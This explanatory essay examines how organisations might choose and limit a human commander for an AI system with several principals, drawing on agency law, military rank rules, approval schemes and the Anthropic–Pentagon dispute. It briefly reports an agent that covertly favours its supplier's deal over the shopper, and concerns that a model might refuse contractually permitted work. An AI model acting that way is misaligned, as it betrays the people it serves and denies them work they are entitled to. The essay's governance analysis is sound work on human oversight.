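# Choosing a human commander for an AI system: rank, experience or lot

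## Principals, commanders and three ways to rank them

An AI system that acts on orders is a computer program that takes instructions in ordinary language and carries them out, for example by sending a message, changing a record, booking transport or spending money. Most such systems now combine a large language model, which is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, with software tools that perform the steps the model writes. Many organisations let several people instruct the same system, and choosing a human commander means settling in advance which of them prevails when they disagree.

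Suppose an AI system books the lorries at a warehouse. The warehouse manager tells it to hold every departure until her staff finish a stock count. Ten minutes later, the sales director tells it to send out one customer's order that afternoon. The company allows both of them to instruct the system, and both have sensible reasons, but the system can't follow both instructions.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe a starker case. A chief executive tells the company's system to halt work on a new model and draft an announcement, while an engineer tells it to continue the work and post updates on his personal blog. This conflict is fairly easy to resolve because the chief executive far outranks the engineer and the blog is a private errand. The warehouse case is harder because the director outranks the manager, but dispatch is the manager's job.

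Designers have mostly built these systems for one user. Yang and colleagues explain that the usual chat format has a single slot for "the user", so anyone who wants a system to serve several people has to paste all their messages into that slot with names in front. They suggest that without an explicit rule for settling conflicts, a model may favor whoever writes most assertively. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) review 58 studies and describe assistants whose handling of identity and authority still centers on one person. They included only studies of such assistants, so the review cannot show how common the pattern is.

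### The basic terms

A principal is a person or body whose instructions an AI system should act on. Chen and colleagues use the word in nearly this sense. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, use it much more broadly, to include AI agents and even the databases and mailboxes those agents access. The broader sense helps engineers trace a chain of permissions through software, but the narrower one is more useful for choosing among humans.

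The commander is the principal whose order prevails when principals disagree, within the limits of the post. The chain of command is the list of principals in which each one's orders prevail over those of everyone below. To produce that list, an organisation needs an eligibility pool, meaning the people who meet the minimum conditions for the post, and a ranking rule, the procedure for putting them in order.

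Yang and colleagues give the problem a mathematical form. Each user $i$ gets some benefit $U_i$ from an action $a$, and each carries a priority weight $w_i$. Slightly simplified, the system should choose

$$\max_{a}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,U_i(a) \quad \text{subject to } a \in \mathcal{F}$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of permitted actions. One thing that can shrink $\mathcal{F}$ is a precedence constraint, which rules out any action that serves a junior's request by sacrificing a senior's conflicting one.

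The precedence constraint can change whose order the system follows. Suppose the director has weight 5, the manager and a shift supervisor have weight 3 each, and each would gain one unit of benefit from getting their way. If the system only sums the weighted benefits, the manager and the supervisor together (6) beat the director (5), as in a weighted vote. With the precedence constraint, the director's order stands however many people oppose it, so only this arrangement has a commander. The others still count, since the manager's orders stand unless they conflict with the director's.

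The formula does not set the weights, which Yang and colleagues describe as externally specified. *Harness-MU* (2026), a proposal for software that governs a model with many users, likewise starts with users who already hold levels in a strictly ordered hierarchy. Someone outside the software therefore has to produce the ranking and deal with disputes between users at the same level, which the ranking cannot settle.

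### Owner, supplier, operator, commander

People often confuse the commander with three other parties. The owner has legal title to the system or the equipment it runs on. The supplier builds or sells the system. The operator, as Surapani and colleagues describe it, is the organisation that configures the system, chooses its tools, sets its policies, issues its credentials and takes operational responsibility for it. In the warehouse, a leasing firm might own the computers and a software company might supply the booking system. The logistics company would be the operator, and the commander is a person inside that company.

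Aviation law separates these roles quite clearly. The Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator of civil flying, counts a person as operating an aircraft if they use it for air navigation, or cause or authorise that use, whether or not they have legal control of it as owner or lessee. The person who commands the flight is someone else. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, that pilot is directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and has the final say over it, including when to take off, even if the owner is aboard as a passenger.

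The operator's policy limits what a commander can order. Surapani and colleagues point out that a user may ask for something the policy forbids, and that an operator may offer tools that a particular user has no right to use. A supplier's influence is harder to see. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) imagine a shopper who asks an AI agent for an item at under $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425 but buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The agent served the company's interest even though only the shopper gave it orders. Some AI developers publish rules that give roles such as developer and user different levels of authority, but these levels can't be used to choose between people who share a role.

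### What it means to be authorised

The law of agency, which covers people who act for others, defines authority in detail. In the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, agency arises when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. An agent has actual authority for an act if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*, a teaching text, focuses on whether the belief is reasonable and whether it rests on the principal's own words or conduct.

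Principals rarely spell everything out, so actual authority includes implied authority, which covers the steps reasonably needed to carry out the task. In Open Casebook's example, one person asks another to repair a car's brakes. The request surely covers picking up a half-inch socket and turning it anticlockwise, and surely doesn't cover opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Ordering parts falls in between, and the casebook leaves it as a question.

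Riedl and Desai give an example in which a principal tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail, spend at most $100 and make sure it arrives by 10 a.m. The agent finds one carrier at $95 and the postal service at $75. Choosing the more expensive carrier because the postal service has been unreliable is probably within the agent's implied authority. Spending $150 is outside it, and the agent may have to pay the extra $50.

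All this applies to the warehouse at two levels. The company gives the manager authority over dispatch, perhaps in a letter of appointment, and this implicitly includes powers the letter doesn't mention, such as holding lorries during a stock count. When the manager gives the booking system an order, she implicitly authorises it to make smaller choices, such as which departures to rebook first. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent must obey lawful instructions from the principal and from anyone the principal designates. A commander is one of these designated persons. The authority comes from the organisation, and nobody acquires it just by claiming it. Even apparent authority, which protects outsiders who reasonably believe that someone speaks for a principal, must trace back to something the principal said or did.

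Agency law helps less with the dispute itself. Two or more coprincipals may appoint one agent for the same matter, but the one-sentence rule that allows this doesn't rank them. An agent who acts for several principals in a transaction between them owes each one good faith, disclosure and fair dealing, but these duties don't determine whether the booking system should send the lorry.

Riedl and Desai warn against treating a software agent as the equal of a human one, because the law can discipline human agents with financial and sometimes criminal penalties, but not software. The legal definition of agency also requires the agent to agree to the relationship, which a program doesn't do. So agency law describes the authority of the people who give the orders quite directly, but the position of the machine that receives them only by analogy.

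### Rank and command

Rank is a person's formal grade in an organisation, which they hold whatever task they are doing, while command attaches to a post. Ordinary offices tend to merge the two, but armed forces, which depend on rank more than most employers, keep them separate. The Department of the Army's *Army Command Policy* (2026) bases command on office and assignment, with grade and seniority making an officer eligible for it. A colonel who hasn't been assigned to a command therefore doesn't have one. Rank still often determines who commands, because responsibility for a unit normally goes to the most senior officer present who is regularly assigned there, which excludes visitors.

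Under *Precedence, Authority and Command*, a chapter of the U.S. Navy's regulations as they stood in 2017, an officer whom the Navy has assigned to command has authority over everyone attached to that command, whatever their rank. Officers aboard as passengers have no authority over the commanding officer, even if they are senior. The exception is a flag officer (an admiral) who is eligible for command at sea and is travelling in a ship that is not a flagship; the commanding officer must obey that passenger. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Authority over passengers* (2014) places passengers in a naval ship or aircraft under the authority of its commanding officer, but allows exceptions.

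A finance vice-president visiting the warehouse may outrank both the manager and the sales director, but his instructions to the booking system have no standing unless the company has made him a principal of that system. He can still give the manager an order, if the company's structure allows it, and she can pass it on to the system.

The U.S. Navy also has a procedure for an officer who receives an order that contradicts another superior's. The officer shows the second superior the original order and explains the conflict in writing. If the second superior insists, the officer obeys and then reports what happened to the first. Under this procedure, the booking system would tell the director about the hold, the director would insist, the lorry would leave and the manager would be notified. If the manager had spoken second, the lorry would have stayed. The procedure resolves the conflict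 and leaves a written record, but the outcome depends on who spoke last, which is one reason to have a chain of command for the system before the orders arrive.

Eligibility also deserves its own decision, because the choice of pool can exclude someone before any ranking starts. American forces differ on who may command, as NDU Press (2017) noted. The opening section of the US code of military justice limits the term "commanding officer" to commissioned officers. Army policy adds warrant officers, who are technical specialists. The Marine Corps Manual also adds noncommissioned officers, subject to limits set by higher authority. A sergeant may therefore be eligible in one service but not in another, even with the same record and skills.

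### The three ranking rules

Ranking by rank sorts the pool by formal grade, highest first. If two people have the same grade, the one with the earlier date of rank (the date from which the grade counts) goes first. Authority here comes from appointment by an institution. The sales director ranks first because the company has placed her above the others through whatever promotion process it uses, regardless of her skill with the booking system. Anyone who doubts the result can check the staff list.

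Ranking by experience sorts the pool by demonstrated competence at the task or with the system. The person at the top prevails because they have shown that they can do the work. The measure may be hours, licences, tests or a record of results, and different measures can give different chains. Suppose the shift supervisor has spent 900 hours with the booking system, the manager 400 and the director ten. Ranking them by hours reverses the order of their grades, but ranking them by years in the freight trade might not.

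Ranking by lot orders the eligible people by a random draw in which each has a known chance. The justification is that everyone in the pool has an equal claim to command. In a pool of $n$ people, a fair draw gives each a $1/n$ chance of coming first. Shuffling all the names produces a full chain of command. With three people there are six possible chains, and each person heads two of them. Organisers can also weight the draw so that the chances are known but unequal, but the more the chances differ, the less an equal claim to command can justify the result.

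An organisation need not choose just one of these, and a US Army rule of 1861 used all three.

### Three tests for a commander

Whichever rule selects the commander, it makes sense to check that the person is authorised, able and answerable to others. The Federal Aviation Administration uses very similar criteria to define a pilot in command. The pilot must have been designated for the flight, must hold the appropriate rating for the aircraft where one applies, and has final authority and responsibility for the operation and safety of the flight.

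The first test is whether the person was designated and whether that designation is still in force. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a principal can revoke an agent's authority, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. If a company removes a manager on Friday and tells her, she has no authority on Monday, even if her login still works.

For the second test, ability means reaching a standard. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a pilot without the required rating may not act as pilot in command of an aircraft that carries another person or flies for hire. Such a rating shows that a pilot is good enough, but not which of two rated pilots is better. Ranking by experience addresses that separate question, so an organisation can apply the second test under any of the three rules, including a draw.

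Answerability concerns what happens after an order is given. Under Department of the Army policy, commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do, and they keep overall responsibility for the result when they delegate authority. The need for such a person is greater with an AI system because the system cannot bear a penalty. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action by an AI agent to be traceable to a human principal, to stay within what that person delegated, and to be open to challenge afterwards. They reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented deployments reliably meet all these requirements from end to end.

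## Setting the limits of the command post

Suppose the logistics company makes the warehouse manager commander of its booking system, and she tells the system to sell two of the lorries. Her order overrides everyone else's, but nobody at the company meant to give her the power to sell lorries. Before appointing anyone, the company should have decided which orders the post covers, how long an appointment lasts, who appoints and removes the holder, and what no commander may order.

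### What the post covers

The easiest way to define the post is by type of action. In *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for controlling AI agents while they work, the designer states in advance whose authority each type of action needs. At the logistics company, the manager might command departures and the sales director might command discounts, while vehicle sales stay outside the system. Some orders fall under two types. Sending one customer's goods early is both a departure and a favour to a customer, so the company also needs a tie-breaking rule, such as counting anything that moves a lorry as a departure. Under that rule, the manager's hold in the earlier dispute stands even though the director outranks her.

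The limits also have to survive delegation. The booking system may pass part of a job to another AI agent with wider permissions than its own. Besanson's solution is to let each agent use only the authority that everyone before it in the sequence also has:

$$\text{auth}_k=\bigcap_{i=0}^{k}\text{authority}(p_i)$$

Here $p_0$ is the person who gave the order, and $p_1$ to $p_k$ are the agents that handle it in turn. If the manager may spend 2,000 dollars on a rebooking, the booking system 500 and a ferry-booking agent 10,000, the ferry agent may spend only 500. Authority can shrink as the order is passed on but never grow, and if none remains, the work stops.

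An appointment can last for a shift, for a project or until further notice. Short appointments limit the damage from a bad choice, but they require more handovers, and after each one the system might keep following the previous commander's instructions. When a company removes the manager in charge of its AI booking system, it has to update the system as well as tell her. Storing an expiry date in the system helps because the manager's authority then ends on that date even if everyone forgets to remove it.

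Someone other than the commander should hold the power to appoint and remove commanders. A commander who can edit the system's list of principals can make herself impossible to remove, which adds to the danger of concentrating control in one person. The appointer doesn't need the right to give the system orders, so a board could choose the commander without ever using the system.

Finally, some orders should fail whoever gives them, because they break the law, the company's policy or the supplier's terms. Besanson wants the strictest prohibitions to be hard constraints, which are checks that block an action before or while the system carries it out. The alternative is to attach a penalty to forbidden actions and let the system weigh it against the benefits. With the weighted sum from Yang and colleagues, the system would then maximise

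$$\sum_{i} w_i\,U_i(a) - k\,v(a)$$

where $v(a)$ is 1 if the action is forbidden and 0 if it isn't. However large the penalty $k$, a forbidden action still gets through if its weighted benefit beats that of the best permitted action by more than $k$. A hard constraint removes the action from the permitted set $\mathcal{F}$, so no benefit can buy it back.

Besanson tried the design on a simulated purchasing task with 50 random seeds. The design let through no forbidden purchases as long as the checks described the prohibitions exactly, which the set-up nearly guarantees. Violations returned when Besanson introduced errors into the checks. A real company's checks will have such errors, since a check for "selling a vehicle" won't catch a 99-year lease unless someone thought of it.

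### One seat or several

Unity of command is the principle that a subordinate answers to one commander at a time. The French mining executive Henri Fayol included it in his principles of management in 1916, and armed forces have long organised themselves around it. With an AI system, the main benefit is that the model never has to decide which of two people to obey. The arrangement is also quick, and everyone knows who gave the order. The drawback is that one person's bad judgement, or one stolen password, is enough to make the system act. The principle only requires that there be one commander at a time, so the company can have different commanders for day and night, or for departures and discounts.

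Some groups have no one to appoint as commander. In *MPAC*, a protocol for AI agents that work for different people, Qian, Fang and Li (2026) describe two engineers whose agents both start rewriting the same login code. Neither engineer has authority over the other's agent, so they must agree, follow a policy they settled earlier or go to an arbiter. At first, the protocol lets only the owners or designated arbiters end a dispute. After an escalation, only an arbiter or the person who received the escalated dispute can end it. Equals can usually manage without a commander, but they need one for disputes they can't settle themselves.

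An organisation can also require every named principal to agree, which Besanson calls all-of authority. For example, a purchase may need approval from the requester, a manager and the finance department. Under any-of authority, one principal's approval is enough, as when any senior doctor can authorise an emergency exception.

All-of authority tends to fail through deadlock, and any-of authority through its weakest approver. Some simple arithmetic shows the size of the problem. Suppose approver $i$ lets a bad order through with probability $b_i$, and blocks a good one, by refusing or by being away, with probability $g_i$. If the approvers err independently, a bad order passes with probability $\prod b_i$ under all-of and $1-\prod(1-b_i)$ under any-of. A good order gets blocked with probability $1-\prod(1-g_i)$ under all-of and $\prod g_i$ under any-of. With $b_i$ at 5% and $g_i$ at 10% for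 everyone, the results are:

| Arrangement | Bad order goes through | Good order gets blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One commander | 5% | 10% |
| All-of, three approvers | 0.0125% | 27.1% |
| Any-of, three approvers | 14.3% | 0.1% |

Replacing one of the three approvers with someone who lets through 40% of bad orders raises the chance that a bad order passes to about 46% under any-of, while under all-of it is still only 0.1%. The any-of figure assumes that the person asking tries all three approvers, but going straight to the careless one would work 40% of the time. Both figures assume that the approvers make mistakes independently. This makes all-of look safer than it is, since approvers who trust each other's checks, or who fear the same boss, tend to make the same mistakes.

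Deadlock can also do harm. Under the protocol from Qian and colleagues, if nobody resolves a conflict in time, the system blocks new changes to the contested part of the work. This protects the login code, but a lorry held up in the same way can miss its ferry.

Besanson requires every approver to agree by default (all-of). Designers who want one approval to be enough (any-of) must declare that and specify who qualifies to approve. This is meant to prevent a system from silently acting on one person's word when that person's authority is incomplete. During a dispute, a human rather than the model must choose between the two rules. The all-of default suits actions where waiting is safe, but it suits an order to stop much less well, because one absent approver could keep a faulty system running. A company could sensibly require all-of to start a risky action and any-of to halt it.

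The best-known all-of rule is the two-person rule for US nuclear weapons. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is with a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. The designers preferred to risk deadlock because a launch that nobody ordered is far worse than a delayed one.

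The rule still leaves command with the US president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent. The officers check that the order is genuine and carry it out. Either officer can hold up their own crew's launch by refusing to turn a key, but neither can pick a different target. Joint approval is therefore compatible with unity of command, as long as the extra approvers can block an order but not replace it. The logistics company could do the same by letting the manager alone decide on departures but requiring a second signature above a certain cost.

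### Existing rules for autonomous machines

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but leaves open where and how they do so. It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human to approve every use of force, as management professor Michael Santoro explains in an essay for the Modern War Institute. The January 2023 version is more specific about prior approval. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must agree before an autonomous weapon enters development, and again before forces receive it. Any one of them can therefore block the weapon, although the deputy secretary of defense can break a deadlock by waiving the review in urgent cases.

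The US rules for small commercial drones, part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, define the post more tightly. Each flight must have a remote pilot in command, a licensed person with the same responsibility and final say as the pilot in command of a crewed aircraft. An unlicensed person may handle the controls only while the remote pilot in command supervises and can take over at once. One person may fly only one drone at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver, a limit poorly suited to software that can fly a whole fleet. In August 2025 the agency proposed separate rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight. These would place more of the responsibility on the operating company and its supervisors.

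A ship's commander is its master. In working groups for the International Maritime Organization's code on autonomous ships, governments agreed that every such ship should have a human master, whatever its level of autonomy. The master need not be aboard but must have the means to intervene. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment, which preserves unity of command. The delegates were more cautious about giving one master several ships at once, and discussed it as a possibility that would need conditions. The organisation planned a voluntary code for May 2026 and a binding one from 2032.

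A company with several AI systems has to decide how many of them one commander can follow closely enough to step in, and the drone and ship rules raise the same question. A manager who is named commander of 12 systems but reads the logs of only two does not in practice command the other ten.

### The supplier's place in the chain

None of these rules gives the manufacturer a role in command. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) raised the question of whether a supplier's terms of use can in effect give it such a role.

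According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had used special Claude models since March 2025, under terms that banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn it told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, and it refused. On the 27th, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company and said he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from defence work and that officials had mostly used for firms tied to foreign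 adversaries. The formal designation followed in early March.

The Pentagon's argument was largely about command. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, wrote in a memo that Anthropic had claimed an approval role in the operational decision chain and might disable or alter the model during an operation. He later traced the approval role to a meeting on 4 December 2025 where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

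Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes his claim that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

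The two sides were describing different arrangements. A ban on a category of use, agreed before deployment, limits what any commander may order, much like the ban on selling lorries, but it doesn't let the supplier choose among the remaining orders. Requiring a phone call to the supplier for approval during an operation would create all-of authority, with the company as one of the principals who must agree to that use. The call would also loosen the ban, because without it the use is never allowed. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond the usage limits.

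Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) set out in its appeal brief. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, holding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. She also relied on undisputed evidence that the company couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The company had no technical means of enforcing its usage limits and couldn't see how the department used the model. She noted that the department was still free to choose another supplier.

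On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way under the other statute, by two votes to one. The majority gave weight to Hegseth's warning that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department thought the contract allowed. Good intentions made no difference, because the legal definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according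 to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The judges disagreed about the facts less than the outcomes of their rulings suggest. Judge Lin stressed that Anthropic had no control after delivery. The Washington majority was concerned with choices a company makes before delivery, which can produce a model that declines certain tasks. The department tests each new Claude model before approving it, which should catch some refusals, but only in situations the testers think to try.

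The case was still open in late November 2026. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the ruling means a law aimed at hostile foreign actors could be used against any government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On 18 November the government replied that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still a risk because its terms ruled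 out work the department needed (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

A company that buys an AI booking system should get the supplier's limits on the system in writing before it appoints a commander. The document should cover what the model will refuse because of its training and whether anyone can grant exceptions. Otherwise, the commander may first learn of a limit when the system rejects an urgent order.

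### Settings fixed before deployment

If training and contract terms decide so much, it may matter less who commands the system when it is used. Santoro makes this argument about weapons. He imagines soldiers with little to go on except a report linking a threat to a white van. Any white van might be harmless or carry explosives, so they look at how it moves, when it appears and what is nearby. Santoro argues that if those cues are regular enough to guide a person, a designer can build them into a model, and that otherwise the person is relying on instinct under stress.

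One objection is that every battle is too new for a model to have learned from. Santoro replies that a tired operator is no better placed to judge a new situation than a model trained on extensive operational data. He concludes that doctrine and design should settle the balance between missing real threats and harming innocent people, and that operators should watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong instead of overruling single decisions.

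The argument depends on the operator having very little time and no more information than the system. That may be true of the soldiers and the van, but the warehouse manager has ten minutes to spare and knows about a stock count that nobody entered in the booking system. Santoro's case also rests on reasoning alone, without a trial that compares human overrides with preset rules.

Even where he is right, somebody has to choose the settings. Suppose the booking system must decide whether to hold a lorry because its load may be wrong. Let $p$ be the probability that the load is wrong, $c_m$ the cost of sending a wrong load and $c_f$ the cost of holding a correct one. Holding the lorry is cheaper on average when $p\,c_m > (1-p)\,c_f$, which means

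$$p > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

If the manager thinks a wrong delivery is four times as bad as a needless hold, the system should hold any lorry with more than a 20% chance of a wrong load. The sales director, who has to deal with the waiting customers, might consider the two equally bad, which raises the threshold to 50%. The formula doesn't determine whose estimate the company should use. This is the same kind of dispute as before, except that the winner now decides every later departure instead of one.

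Santoro accepts much of this, since he wants people to set the parameters and monitor the system in use. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, puts more weight on the person in command. He argues that ordering an AI agent into a position doesn't make it answerable, so human commanders must own every authority and every risk. His practical experience is a hobby project in which dozens of agents search for underpriced computer hardware. This is weak evidence about military operations, but his point about answerability doesn't depend on it.

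Settings also go out of date. A threshold that worked in summer may hold far too many lorries in December, so someone needs the authority to change it. Changes are quick if the commander can make them alone, but she can then rewrite the limits she works under. The company could instead treat changes to the settings as a separate class of action that needs all-of approval. A reasonable compromise is to let the commander tighten a limit alone but require a second person's agreement to loosen one.

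## Choosing the commander by rank

Once the logistics company has defined the post, the quickest way to fill it is to choose the first eligible person on the staff list. Armed forces have long experience of making the order of such lists unambiguous, and the American rules show how much detail this requires.

### Grade, date of rank and eligibility

The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the federal law that governs the American military, puts the grades of commissioned officers in a single order, from general and admiral down to second lieutenant and ensign. Officers of the same grade rank by date of rank. If those dates match, the defense secretary's regulations determine who is senior, and those regulations must treat the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force alike.

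If $g_i$ is an officer's grade and $d_i$ the date of rank, officer $i$ ranks above officer $j$ when

$$g_i > g_j \quad\text{or}\quad \left(g_i = g_j \ \text{and}\ d_i < d_j\right)$$

The commander is the highest person on this list who is eligible to command. The organisation can remove ineligible people before or after sorting the list, and the result is the same. Suppose a base has two colonels, one with a date of rank in March 2021 and the other in June 2023. The first would normally command, but if the first is a chaplain, the second commands, because Army chaplains hold rank without command.

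The Navy restricts command by eligibility as well as rank. Only line officers (those trained for general command) who are eligible for command at sea can take over a ship from its captain, so a surgeon cannot do so even if he is the more senior officer. Federal law also requires the captain of an aircraft carrier to be a naval aviator or a naval flight officer. Under such rules, candidates must have some knowledge of the system they would command, and rank decides among those who qualify.

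Titles are a poor guide to seniority. A Navy captain is equal in rank to an Army colonel and three grades above an Army captain. Under Department of the Army policy, people address a lieutenant colonel as "Colonel" and every chaplain as "Chaplain". Pay grades are more reliable but still not enough, since a corporal and a specialist are both E-4 but the specialist ranks just below. An AI system that inferred seniority from email signatures would get several of these cases wrong, so whoever sets it up should enter the order of seniority directly. Companies have the same problem, and no statute establishes whether a "director" in sales is equal to a "head" in finance.

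The date of rank can also reflect a little of an officer's experience, with a written record of how it was counted. For a promoted officer, the date is normally that of appointment to the new grade. For someone who joins as an officer, the military department sets the date and has to reflect any credit it awarded for earlier commissioned service, advanced education or special experience. The department can also adjust the date when unusual circumstances delay a promotion. If the new date falls before the Senate approved the appointment, the department must send a Senate committee the officer's name and the reasons for the change.

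### Putting a junior over a senior

Rank determines command only by default. When two or more eligible officers of the same grade serve in the same area or organisation, the U.S. Code allows the president to give command to any of them, regardless of seniority. A 1991 executive order delegated this power to the defense secretary, and Army policy also covers designating a junior officer of the same grade. So a colonel promoted in 2023 can lawfully command one promoted in 2021, but this rule doesn't allow a lieutenant colonel to command either of them.

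When forces from different services join or serve together, a separate provision gives command of them all to the highest-ranking eligible officer present, unless the president directs otherwise. Here the text doesn't limit the president to officers of one grade. Retired officers have no right to command unless they are back on active duty. A company might want a similar rule for a former chief executive who stays on as an adviser and can still log in to the AI system.

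The logistics company could copy this arrangement fairly easily. Grade would decide who commands the booking system unless someone senior to all the candidates had named another person in writing. That would let the company put the warehouse manager above the sales director for departures, which is probably what it wants. The exception has to be written before a dispute starts, because if the managing director could issue one during an argument about a lorry, the managing director, rather than rank, would decide the argument.

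### The case for rank

A chain of command based on rank requires two facts about each person, and the personnel office already has both. Everyone can work out the order before anything goes wrong. In an emergency, two people could argue for an hour over who understands the booking system better, but they can quickly look up who has the higher grade. Rank is also hard to manipulate at short notice, because most promotions happened years earlier for reasons unrelated to the current dispute.

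Michael Piellusch and Tom Galvin, writing for the US Army War College's online journal War Room (2026), question whether a strict chain of command still suits modern armies, but they credit it with timely decisions and clear responsibility. They also mention an older purpose, which was to get frightened soldiers to advance. That purpose doesn't carry over to AI, since a booking system will follow the warehouse manager once the manager is on its list of principals. But the people who lose the argument still have to accept the result, and staff who are used to deferring to a director may resent an order from a supervisor.

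Senior people may also be better at judging priorities, even if they have less technical skill. The sales director has barely used the booking system, but she may know that the customer waiting for the lorry is about to cancel a contract worth more than the whole stock count. Many disputes between principals are about such priorities. Someone responsible for more of the business has more reason to weigh them all, though she may just favor her own department.

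*Who May Command?* (Nguyen, 2026), an essay by the head of the Boston Global Forum think tank, restates two principles from earlier papers in the same series, that "capability confers no legitimacy" and that nobody can certify their own legitimacy. In Nguyen's account, authority over a machine must pass from the rights and consent of the people affected, through institutions bound by law, to a specific human. Only then does the machine receive a narrow mandate, which the human can revoke. By this reasoning, a shift supervisor who takes over the booking system because she is the best at using it has no right to do so, even if all her decisions are good.

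This principle supports formal appointment, whether or not the choice is made by rank. If the company formally decides that the most experienced person will command, the supervisor has as good a mandate as the director would have had. A person chosen by a draw that the company has authorised has an equally good mandate. The principle rules out self-appointment, as agency law does. Rank has a practical advantage, since the promotion papers already exist and anyone can trace them back to the body that issued them.

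Nguyen would not accept formal rank as sufficient. His essay describes a dictatorship whose officials, all of whom may hold valid ranks, keep a surveillance system under perfect human command and use it to track dissent. He proposes testing whether the people who conferred the authority can see how the commander uses it and take it back. He also admits that the two halves of his doctrine conflict, because the logging and shutdown controls that keep a machine under command also work very well for controlling people. He therefore argues that no single authority should ever hold all of those controls. The essay offers principles rather than evidence, and its account of consent fits governments better than companies, whose managers get their authority from owners and contracts.

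### Evidence from mountains and cockpits

A commander with lawful authority can still lead badly. The best-known study of whether strict hierarchy helps groups under pressure found both benefits and harms. Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky (2015), in *Hierarchical Cultural Values Predict Success and Mortality in High-Stakes Teams*, analysed records of 30,625 climbers from 56 countries on 5,104 Himalayan expeditions. They used international surveys to score how strongly each country's culture endorses hierarchy. Expeditions from more hierarchical countries got more climbers to the summit, but more of their climbers died.

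The researchers found neither effect among solo expeditions, which suggests that both come from how group members treat one another. In a separate experiment, expert climbers from 27 countries expected a hierarchical culture to improve a team's coordination but to make its members less willing to share information. That would explain both effects. A team that follows its leader without argument climbs efficiently, but it also keeps climbing when a junior member notices the weather changing and doesn't say so.

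This evidence is decent but indirect. The scores describe national cultures, and nobody measured how strictly each expedition leader gave orders. The results held when the researchers controlled for risk preferences and many features of the countries and expeditions, but a study of past records can't rule out every other difference between, say, a Japanese team and a Danish one.

In 1994 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, reviewed 37 major airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. The captain and first officer of an airliner usually take turns flying while the other monitors, but the captain was flying in just over 80% of these accidents.

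How bad that looks depends on how often captains fly. If $c$ is the share of accidents with the captain at the controls and $s$ is the share of all flights on which the captain flies, the accident rate with the captain flying, relative to the rate with the first officer flying, is

$$R=\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-s}{s}$$

With $c$ at 0.8 and an even split of flights, $R$ is 4. If captains fly 60% of the time, $R$ falls to about 2.7, and the difference disappears only if they fly 80% of the time. Captains tend to keep the difficult flights, so part of the gap probably reflects bad weather and awkward airports. But the board also found that the monitoring pilot failed to notice or challenge an error in 31 of the 37 accidents. A captain who sees a first officer make a mistake can take over, while a first officer who sees the captain make one has to decide whether to speak up.

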